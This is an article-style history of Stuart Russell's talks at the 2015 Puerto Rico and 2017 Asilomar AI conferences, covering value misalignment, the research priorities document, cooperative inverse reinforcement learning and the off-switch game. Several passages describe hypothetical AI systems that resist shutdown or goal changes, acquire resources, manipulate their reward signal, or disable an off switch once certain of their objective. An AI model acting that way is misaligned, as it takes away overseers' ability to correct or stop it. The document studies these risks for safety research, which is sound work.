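# Stuart Russell at the Puerto Rico and Asilomar AI conferences, 2015 to 2017

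## Russell, the Future of Life Institute and the two conferences

Stuart Russell is a British-American computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig of Google he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In January 2015 and January 2017 he helped organise and spoke at invitation-only conferences on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, held the first in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and the second at Asilomar, California. Both brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with economists, lawyers, philosophers and people who had worried for years about superintelligent machines, which would far exceed human abilities.

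Russell came from the mainstream of AI research. According to *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's list of participants for Puerto Rico, he earned a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate at Stanford in 1986, and went on to hold a chair at Berkeley. He worked on machine learning, probabilistic modelling, the theory of rational decisions, and a seismic monitoring system that helps the United Nations verify a nuclear treaty.

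### Russell on AI risk before 2015

The first edition of the textbook, published in 1995, closes with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell concedes that the section reached no firm conclusions. Its tone was also fairly light. On the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he reproduced a textbook passage that ends "Something to think about, anyway" after describing futurists who thought humanity's survival might matter less once it had created higher intelligences.

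In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in the field had no interest in the long-term impact of major advances, according to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was then looking into the social implications of AI.

By his own account, Russell had decided by 2013 that what happens if AI research succeeds was possibly the most important question facing humanity. On 9 August of that year he chaired a panel in Beijing, "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?", at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), an Oxford research group with a member on the panel, described IJCAI as the main international gathering of AI researchers. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, which are a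 few dozen lines long, Russell wrote that researchers believe they can succeed, that an industrial and military race is under way, and that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". He then asked, without giving answers, what the plausible best and worst cases are, whether the solutions are technical or societal, and what to do now.

The Beijing slides contain Russell's "biggest event" line, so he gave the warning to his own field three months before he gave it to an audience of mostly retired Londoners at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in November 2013. In *Human Compatible*, however, he writes that he first tried out his ideas in public at the gallery, and he traces the line to that talk.

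Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, one of the panellists, wrote up the Beijing session a few weeks later in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). She describes a full hall on a Friday afternoon and about 45 minutes of discussion, including an argument over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. As far as she could recall, Russell wanted AI researchers to follow the example set under Nixon by the people working on biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists. Bryson would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted that.

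By the time he spoke with GiveWell, Russell had something closer to a research agenda. GiveWell's staff compiled the notes of the conversation, so the wording is theirs. Russell expected the effects of AI to be large and probably positive on balance, but with very high variance. He said the field neglected the risks because the subject had a science-fiction reputation, researchers heard any talk of danger as an attack on their work, and studying it took time from other projects. He thought the main obstacle, though, was the lack of a technical framework for rigorous work. He proposed a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, then a few years to publish a framework and get some results before seriously approaching government funders.

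Two months later, on 19 April 2014, the Huffington Post ran a review of the film *Transcendence* by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent published a version under the title *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the "biggest event" line near the top. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

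### Objectives, misalignment and inverse reinforcement learning

The worry starts from a definition of intelligence that was already orthodox in AI. A machine, as Russell explains in *Human Compatible*, counts as intelligent insofar as what it does is likely to bring about its objectives. The mathematical form of this is an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome s a number, and an estimate P(s | a) of how probable each outcome is after each action a. It takes the action with the highest value of

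EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

No real machine computes this sum over the whole future. Chess programs look about a dozen moves ahead and estimate the rest, as Russell explained in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. Still, the formula shows that the objective, U, comes from outside the machine. Better learning improves P, and faster search improves the choice of a, but neither supplies U. The designers of DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, gave it the score on the screen as its objective.

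Value alignment is the task of making U match what people want, and value misalignment is the failure to do so. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment published on the website Edge that November, gave two reasons to take misalignment seriously. One is that human values are very hard to pin down, so U may well be somewhat off, and even a small error in U can have large effects. Suppose the world has n variables and U depends on only k of them. An optimiser will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, because it will trade any of them for a little more U wherever it can, right up to the limit. If people happened to care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. An optimiser is indifferent to variables with no bearing on U, so the argument holds only if the neglected variables compete with the measured ones for time, matter or money, as they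 frequently do in the real world.

The other reason is instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any objective. A program whose objective is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can will calculate more if it keeps running and gets more computers. Staying switched on and acquiring hardware therefore raise its expected utility, although nobody wrote either goal into U. Russell stressed that this requires only competent decisions, not consciousness or malice. The machine must also be able to affect its off switch or obtain more hardware, and DQN could do neither because it could act only inside the game.

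GiveWell's notes already raised doubts about the two obvious ways to give a machine the right U. If people write the function by hand, it may lead to unacceptable decisions they did not foresee. Reinforcement learning, where the machine receives rewards and works out which behaviour brings the most, does not remove the difficulty, because someone must still define when the machine gets a reward. According to the notes, the only available model was child-rearing, and whether its principles would carry over to machines was "a very open question".

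Russell had worked on another approach in the 1990s, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that observed behaviour maximises. His example in the Quanta interview is a domestic robot watching its owner in the morning. The owner crawls out of bed, grinds up some brown round things in a noisy machine, does something complicated with steam and milk, and then seems happy. The robot should learn that coffee is part of what this person values in the morning.

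Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in three pages. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed it for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and its actions set the probabilities of the next state. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, is optimal, and derived three algorithms for finding a reward function.

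The basic difficulty with IRL is that many reward functions always fit the observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Observation alone can't identify a single reward function, so the method needs some other basis for choosing one. Ng and Russell also assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. A robot that makes this assumption will infer that an owner who burns the milk every morning likes burnt milk.

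In 2000, Ng and Russell proposed using IRL for apprenticeship learning, where a machine acquires a skill from a demonstrator, and for studying what natural systems such as animals are optimising. They did not list safety as a use. It's hard to say when Russell connected IRL with the risk from advanced AI. GiveWell's notes from February 2014 don't mention it, though a summary could have left it out. In his Edge comment of November 2014, he called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" but named no method. His Puerto Rico slides of January 2015 include IRL and a sketch of a cooperative version (CIRL), which he and his colleagues had developed into a formal game by the time of Asilomar. *AI and Uncertainty*, a later magazine article, describes a winter evening in 2014 when Russell, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro, realised that people should build AI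 to support moments like that one. These sources don't date the proposal to a particular month, but it was probably no more than about a year old when he presented it in Puerto Rico.

### FLI and its two meetings

According to *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, five people founded FLI in 2014: Tegmark, who teaches physics at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, dates the official launch to 24 May, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. Russell was linked to the group at least a month earlier. He and Tegmark had written the *Transcendence* review together, and the version in The Independent lists FLI among four non-profit institutes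 doing serious research on the issue. By July 2015 he sat on the advisory boards of FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, according to 33rd Square's *The Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

The Puerto Rico conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Russell was one of eleven members of the scientific organising committee, alongside Norvig, Tegmark and the three founders of DeepMind. Ten months earlier, GiveWell's notes had listed three other members, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Bart Selman of Cornell and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, as worth talking to about AI risk. The fourth person listed, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave a talk at the conference.

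FLI's caption to the group photograph names nearly eighty people. Elon Musk attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The programme covered economics, law and ethics, the prospects for human-level AI, and a possible "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve their own design. Russell gave one of the four overview talks on the first morning. Afternoons began with breakout sessions on the beach.

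Russell had told GiveWell that he wanted a dozen researchers to spend a week or two building a technical framework, and that he expected funding to come afterwards. The San Juan conference instead had several times as many people for less than three days, with a much broader agenda, and the money came before any such framework. The conference was tied to an open letter and a research priorities document, and Musk then provided money for research. Quanta Magazine reported that about 300 groups had applied for it by the end of March.

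The second meeting was larger. FLI held a workshop for its grant recipients from 3 to 5 January 2017, followed by the conference itself, which ended on 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 participants, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and the Open Philanthropy Project. Russell remained on the scientific organising committee, which had shrunk to seven members, all of whom had served in 2015. He spoke in the workshop's session on value learning, gave one of the opening keynotes, and joined a panel on superintelligence. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of the same conference.

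Russell was at Asilomar as an organiser, a speaker and a recipient of FLI's money, and he also sat on its advisory board. This overlap is hardly surprising in so small a field, but it means that FLI's descriptions of his part come from an organisation that has a stake in him, as he does in it.

### What the participants agreed to keep private

FLI admitted no media to the Puerto Rico conference and applied what it called "Chatham House Rules". The usual Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. FLI's stricter version barred anyone from sharing a person's talk or statements without that person's permission. For Asilomar, FLI had a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), and posted slides and videos only with the speaker's approval.

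The public record of the 2017 meeting is much fuller than that of the 2015 meeting. For 2015, FLI released slides from most of the speakers, though none from Musk or Hassabis, and its programme links to no videos. Russell's talk therefore survives only as bullet points. For 2017, there are slides and a video of his keynote, a video of the superintelligence panel, and slides from his workshop talk. There is little record of the breakout sessions from either year beyond what participants later chose to share. Some of the detail that Russell's proposal seems to gain between 2015 and 2017 may only reflect the better record of the second talk.

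## Russell's Puerto Rico talk and the research priorities document

Russell spoke on the morning of 3 January 2015, after talks on law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI. The Future of Life Institute's published programme does not list him on any panel, including at the session on an intelligence explosion on the afternoon of 4 January. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks at that session, and its agenda included the "Containment problem". Russell may still have joined a panel, because the programme's lists begin with "Panelists include" and so may be incomplete.

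### The case for concern

Russell began his slides by saying that AI researchers want to build intelligent systems, "the more intelligent, the better", and believe they can succeed. He added that deep learning was bringing rapid advances in speech and vision, and that companies were in an arms race because small improvements are worth billions once a product such as speech recognition becomes usable. He then imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing the United Nations to warn that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message.

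Russell first rejected several poor reasons for worrying about AI. He called it a misconception that machines have an IQ, and quoted a 2014 Harvard Business Review forecast that by 2025 theirs would be higher than that of 90% of Americans. He expected machines to develop several narrow abilities first and general intelligence later. He wrote that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but breakthroughs are hard to predict, so a non-negligible chance of it in the medium term was reason enough to start work. He also argued that a dangerous machine would need only an internet connection, not an army of robots, since people already change the world with words. In his Edge comment, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he had likewise said that many arguments for AI risk were unconvincing, but that those of Bostrom and the AI researcher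 Steve Omohundro remained largely unchallenged.

That left value misalignment, which he described as AI that is extremely good at achieving something other than what we really want. He put asterisks on "we" and "really", presumably because neither word is easy to define. His examples of objectives were calculating pi, making paper clips and curing cancer. Almost everyone wants a cure for cancer, but a machine told to minimise the number of people with cancer could do so by killing the patients. He added "goal integrity" to the instrumental goals of staying switched on and gaining resources. A machine that calculates pi will calculate fewer digits if someone gives it a different objective, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

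Russell treated misuse as a separate problem, in which the machine's goals match those of a malicious group. Synthetic biology and nuclear fission have the same problem, which requires security and perhaps regulation.

### When an objective leaves something out

One bullet point repeated the claim from Russell's Edge comment that an optimiser often sets whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. Suppose a machine has ten units of some resource to split between x and y. People value x times y, so the best split is five and five, worth 25. The machine's objective is x alone. Each unit moved from y to x adds one to x, so the machine puts all ten units into x, and people get 10 × 0 = 0.

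The word "often" matters because the claim may not hold for every target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, responds to Russell's original version of the claim. It argues that the claim is likely to hold when a machine pushes some variable to an unusual value, but that this is less obvious when the target is modest. In the ten-unit example, a machine told to bring x to five and stop has no reason to touch the other five units.

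The post then argues that modest targets are not fully safe. Suppose a machine runs a widget factory and its score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, so that it does best at exactly 15. Random events disturb production, and the expected score works out as

E[−(w − 15)²] = −Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4. If the machine seizes control of its suppliers and cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, it scores −0.01. So it has an incentive to take control of its surroundings even though its target is only 15 widgets. This seems right, but the incentive is much weaker than for a machine that maximises w. It can gain at most 4 points from control, and a modest penalty for seizing suppliers would cancel that gain, if the designers thought to include one.

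### Candidate remedies

Russell proposed "provably beneficial AI", followed on the slide by "Yes, but how?" He went through several answers and raised a doubt about most of them.

One proposal was to seal the system off from its environment, with the qualification "But not completely!" A machine with no output is useless, and any output that people read gives it some influence over them. Another proposal was to limit the machine to answering questions. Russell asked whether a superintelligent question-answerer could work without an agent inside it that directs its computations. To answer a hard question, a program has to decide which lines of reasoning to pursue and which to drop. It makes those decisions in pursuit of an objective, so the original problem may recur within the question-answerer.

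In a stepwise approach, a superintelligent verifier would check the design of each new agent before anyone deploys it. This helps only if verifying that an agent makes decisions of a certain quality is easier than making decisions of that quality, and Russell left open whether it is. Unlike checking a finished sudoku, which is easier than solving one, verifying an agent means judging decisions it hasn't made yet, in situations nobody has listed.

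He also wanted a formal theory of agents that researchers could use to establish whether an agent really has a given goal and whether it can ever violate a given condition. He gave two examples of such conditions, which are in some tension with each other. People would like proof that a machine can't modify its own primary goals, and also that it can't stop people from modifying them.

In his interview with Quanta Magazine a few months later, Russell explained how quickly such proofs get hard. It would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, the Atari program, can never change its goal of raising the score. The proof is harder for a robot that could reach into the console and alter the score itself. For systems that act on the physical world, he pointed to air traffic control, where researchers make very conservative assumptions about aircraft, for instance assuming only that their acceleration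 stays within certain limits. Their proofs hold as long as real aircraft stay within those limits. Programs that rewrite themselves raise a further difficulty, because Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually halt. Russell didn't know how much this would matter in practice, since an AI system would base its changes on its existing program and its experience rather than turn into an arbitrary program.

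Russell discussed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the most detail. He hoped for theorems about "probably approximately aligned" learning, a play on the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, under which a learner's error will very probably stay below a chosen bound. He also sketched cooperative IRL (CIRL), which at this stage was only a list of components. In CIRL, the machine and the humans are players in one game. The aim was a reward function whose Nash equilibria, the outcomes where no player gains by changing strategy alone, are the best ones for the humans. The machine would start with a broad range of hypotheses about what people want and would be averse to risk, so it would explore cautiously.

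The last part was an analysis of how much humans lose, depending on the error in the machine's estimate of their values and on its intelligence. The ten-unit example gives a simple version. If the machine maximises x but is a poor optimiser and reaches only x = 7, people still get 7 × 3 = 21. At x = 9 they get 9, and at x = 10 nothing, so a more capable machine with the same wrong objective does more harm. The kind of error also matters. A machine that maximises x + 0.9y gives y nearly full weight, but it still puts everything into x, and people get 0. A machine that maximises x^0.6 · y^0.4 settles on x = 6 and y = 4, and people get 24 of the possible 25. Both objectives have the wrong weights, but the second falls to zero when either good runs out, as people's own does.

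Russell told Quanta that a machine might never understand some "bits and pieces left in the corners" of human values, but that if it had the basics right, one should be able to show that it couldn't be very harmful. This seems to conflict with his own bullet point, because anything the machine misses in those corners is an omitted value. As the example shows, he could still be right, but only if "the basics" include the overall shape of what people want as well as a list of its main components. In the same interview, he said he didn't know whether more intelligent systems would need better and better value functions or would continue to behave well with the old ones.

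Russell listed the obvious difficulties with learning human values on a slide: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and values differ between individuals and cultures. But he also pointed to the vast amount of evidence about what people do and how others judge it. In the interview he gave books, films and the web as sources for learning "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". He also saw a commercial incentive, since a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat, would destroy the market for domestic robots. That is a good reason to expect companies to fix errors that customers can see, but a weaker one for errors that show up only once machines are far more capable.

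### Replies to four objections

Russell answered "It'll never happen" with an episode from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard came up with the idea of a neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell's slide follows this immediately with Szilard's memory of switching everything off and going home, with very little doubt that the world was headed for grief. Szilard was describing an experiment with uranium in March 1939, more than five years later, though a reader of the slide could easily think he meant the same night.

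The episode shows that a leading expert's confident "never" can be poor evidence. Russell picked a case in which the expert was wrong, so it can't establish how often such experts are wrong, but his argument needed only a non-negligible chance of success, and the example is fair for that purpose. The five-year gap arguably supports him too, because people could have used that time to prepare. His next slide made a similar point about AI, that commercial and military momentum would only grow, while community standards take time to develop and global regulation takes longer.

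The slide for "It's too late to stop it" has no written reply. Russell replied to "You can't control research" that biologists had done it. At a 1975 workshop at Asilomar, where FLI would meet in 2017, they restricted their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and the US Food and Drug Administration later banned modification of the human germline. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a regulator with legal powers imposed the germline ban and no industry was making billions from the banned activity, whereas Russell had opened his talk by describing an arms race between companies.

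The last objection was "You're just Luddites!!" Russell replied that he wanted AI research to continue, with good outcomes as part of the field's job, just as containment is part of fusion research. He called this common sense rather than "Ethics of AI", a label he had also resisted on the Beijing panel in 2013. In a later set of slides, he asked whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment.

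### Who wrote the research priorities document

Russell closed by warning that AI researchers might be rushing "blindfolded" towards success. If so, he wrote, the field had to define itself in a fundamentally different way. He repeated this demand that May in a public lecture in Cambridge, whose abstract calls for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" (Krakovna 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*).

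*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, dated 23 January 2015, is much milder. It presents its agenda as a "natural continuation" of earlier efforts, such as a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to a footnote, Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted the initial version, with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organisers. The footnote also lists seventeen other people who gave feedback, including Hassabis, Horvitz and Selman.

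Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's one-line web entry, *Organizer / technical agenda author* (2015), links to the document. No name appears in the entry, but the credit is probably Dewey's, since he was the only one of the three drafters from the institute.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, treated the priorities as a result of the conference. Drafting had probably started earlier, since the reference list includes a website consulted on 27 November 2014.

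### What the document covers

The document has a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half begins with questions of economics and law, such as which jobs machines will take over first, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. It then turns to computer science, which it divides into verification, validity, security and control. The long-term half, on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, uses the same four headings.

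| | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proofs that an operating system's core won't crash | Systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Are those the right requirements? | A robot vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal | Aligning a system's values with people's |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate the system? | Software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug | "Containers" for systems that may themselves be harmful |
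| Control | Can people correct the system while it runs? | Handing a car back to its driver | Systems that don't resist shutdown |

Verification can establish only that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Validity concerns how a system that passes this test can still do harm, because φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. The document's example of a wrong requirement, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the goal should have been a clean floor. Because the robot can also empty its dirt container, it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again.

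No proof would catch this mistake, because the robot does exactly what ψ requires. The research priorities document states that "it is not possible to verify the specification", since nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. This seriously limits the "provably beneficial AI" of Russell's talk. The document also offers little encouragement for "probably approximately aligned" learning, because the guarantees on which Russell modelled that phrase apply mostly to unrealistically simple settings and need prohibitively large samples even there.

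The long-term passage on value alignment starts from the difficulty of writing values down. The drafters wrote that encoding even a literal version of the law is far beyond current methods and would work badly, because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly. Reinforcement learning is subject to a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A capable system may manipulate its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The drafters therefore favoured research on systems that acquire values while running. They wrote that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach" and also listed alternatives.

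The document's section on control discusses how a system might try to stay switched on as a means to its other goals. It calls systems "corrigible" if they don't resist being shut down or given another task, and describes work on them as "tractable and useful". It suggests designing a utility function that gives a system no reason to avoid shutdown, and running experiments on simple systems that try to acquire resources.

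The research priorities document justified spending on such remote problems by comparing it to home insurance, which makes sense even though a fire is unlikely. It also quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a view Russell had left off his slides.

### From January to *AI Magazine*

*AI Magazine* published the document on 31 December 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015). The text is mostly the same, with some revealing changes.

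The January text quoted Rutherford's "moonshine" without mentioning Szilard. In the magazine, Russell and colleagues added that Rutherford spoke less than 24 hours before Szilard's invention, which gives the story its force. They also corrected the account of IRL. In the January text, the system infers the preferences of another actor, "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself". That is wrong, or at least misleading, because IRL assumes that the actor's behaviour is good by the actor's own standards, however the actor acquired that behaviour. The magazine text refers instead to a "rational or nearly rational actor", which allows for some human error.

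The three authors added a reply in the conclusion to people who had called the agenda "anti-AI". They wrote that they "vigorously contest" this charge, and argued that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the impact of their work is beneficial.

Russell may have been responsible for these changes, but the document doesn't record who wrote what, so attributing any passage to him is inference. He had told the Szilard story in his talk and had helped to invent IRL, and the reply to "anti-AI" resembles his reply to "Luddites". But the organisers also shared material freely. A joke that carmakers who halve road deaths will get lawsuits instead of thank-you notes appears both in the document and, with different numbers, in FLI's conference programme. The term "corrigible" isn't on Russell's slides, so that passage may well have come from someone else.

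### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute attached the document to a four-paragraph open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter has the same title as the document and shares much of its introduction. It recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial" and doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction.

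According to Quanta Magazine, Russell drafted the letter and was the first to sign it, and CSER also credited him with writing it. FLI's page lists no author and gives Tegmark as the contact for questions. The letter shares a lot with a document Russell wrote with two other people, so he surely had a part in it, but he may not have written it alone. The evidence that he signed first is thin. Quanta also called Musk the 37th signatory, which matches his place in FLI's list of prominent names. That list seems to be ordered by profession, with AI researchers ahead of entrepreneurs and entrepreneurs ahead of economists, so Russell's place at the top may have nothing to do with when he signed.

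More than 8,000 people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and the founders of DeepMind. Many could sign without sharing Russell's fears. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) collects short essays that computer scientists wrote that same January. Norvig, a signatory who was Russell's co-author and a fellow organiser of the conference, objected that the idea of an intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. Tom Dietterich, who also signed and was then president of AAAI, took seriously the danger of machines that build more capable machines, but thought it easy in practice to limit the resources a new system may use.

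## Russell's Asilomar talks on provably beneficial AI

Russell came to Asilomar with results from "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", a project funded by a $342,727 grant from FLI and described in Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016). The plan was to extend inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what someone wants from their behaviour, into a cooperative game. The project also had to allow for human limits. For example, a machine shouldn't conclude that people don't want to cure cancer because they haven't done so.

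In August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that the Open Philanthropy Project had awarded Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center, with Russell as its head. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that FLI and DARPA, the US military's research agency, also contributed. That year Russell also wrote two papers with his Berkeley colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, and he drew on these papers in both of his Asilomar talks.

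### The workshop talk and the keynote

On 4 January 2017 Russell gave FLI's grant recipients a talk titled *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. Two days later he gave a keynote, *Provably Beneficial AI*, to the full conference. The keynote repeated much of the case for concern from Puerto Rico and addressed more objections. Some people had compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, and he replied that AI research was more like spending billions on moving humanity there with no plan for what to breathe. Others expected humans and AI to work in teams, and he replied that a team first needs a shared objective. He told those who would just switch the machine off that a superintelligent machine would surely think of that too.

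His proposal consisted of "three simple ideas". The robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible. The robot is initially uncertain what those values are. The best source of information about them is human behaviour.

Together these ideas contradict the assumption that someone outside the system specifies the objective, an assumption Russell attributed to AI, economics, statistics and control theory. Researchers had handled uncertainty about the world since the early 1980s, he said, but had largely ignored uncertainty about the objective. This does no harm in standard decision problems, because an agent that can't learn more about its objective may as well maximise the average of the possible objectives. The uncertainty matters when something in the environment, such as a person's behaviour, provides information about the objective.

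Russell applied the same reasoning to wireheading, where a reinforcement learning system takes control of its own reward signal. He argued that the signal is a human action that gives evidence about the true reward, and that the mathematical framework mistakenly equated the two. A robot would learn nothing about what its owner wants by pressing its own reward button, so it would have no reason to press it.

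Russell also set out a research plan in the keynote. Researchers should define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, prove that people are better off with the robot, and then gradually make the problem more realistic. He labelled the result a "desired theorem", so he wasn't claiming to have proved it in general.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The formal problem he had in mind was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They saw two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. The second is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently,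 as if no robot were there, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it.

In a CIRL game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior probability for each possible θ, which it updates as it watches the human. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, although nobody programs either behaviour.

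The paper illustrates this with a human and a robot who make staples and paperclips. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at $0.51 and a paperclip at $0.49, while the robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar and considers every split equally likely.

A human working alone would make two staples, worth $1.02. A robot using plain IRL would infer that a staple is worth between 50 cents and a dollar, or 75 cents on average, and make 90 staples, worth $45.90 to the human, for a total of $46.92. If the human instead makes one staple and one paperclip, they are worth two cents less than two staples, but the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth $50, for a total of $51. Russell (2019) showed these totals in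 a later talk, also called *Provably Beneficial AI*.

Computing the best pair of strategies is harder in realistic cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state of its world. The robot then needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The reduction makes the problem exponentially easier than the general one of two cooperating agents with private information, but POMDPs are still hard to solve.

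### The off-switch game

Any robot with a fixed objective has a reason to stay switched on because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that is unsure of its objective would not disable its off switch.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

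Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the outcome is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. The average value of waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

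Waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. At the workshop, Russell compared this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Here, the information is the human's decision.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

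Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

This exceeds 4 only if e is below 0.3. The threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so in this example the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than it would. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, the threshold drops to 0.05. If it is certain that U = +10, it gains nothing by waiting for even a perfect human, and it loses by waiting for one who sometimes makes mistakes.

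Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a somewhat more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They didn't think a robot should always defer to a human. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, they wrote, shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with exaggerated doubts is of little use. In the paper's simulations, the human gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. The model also leaves out other sources of information about U. If the robot had one, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

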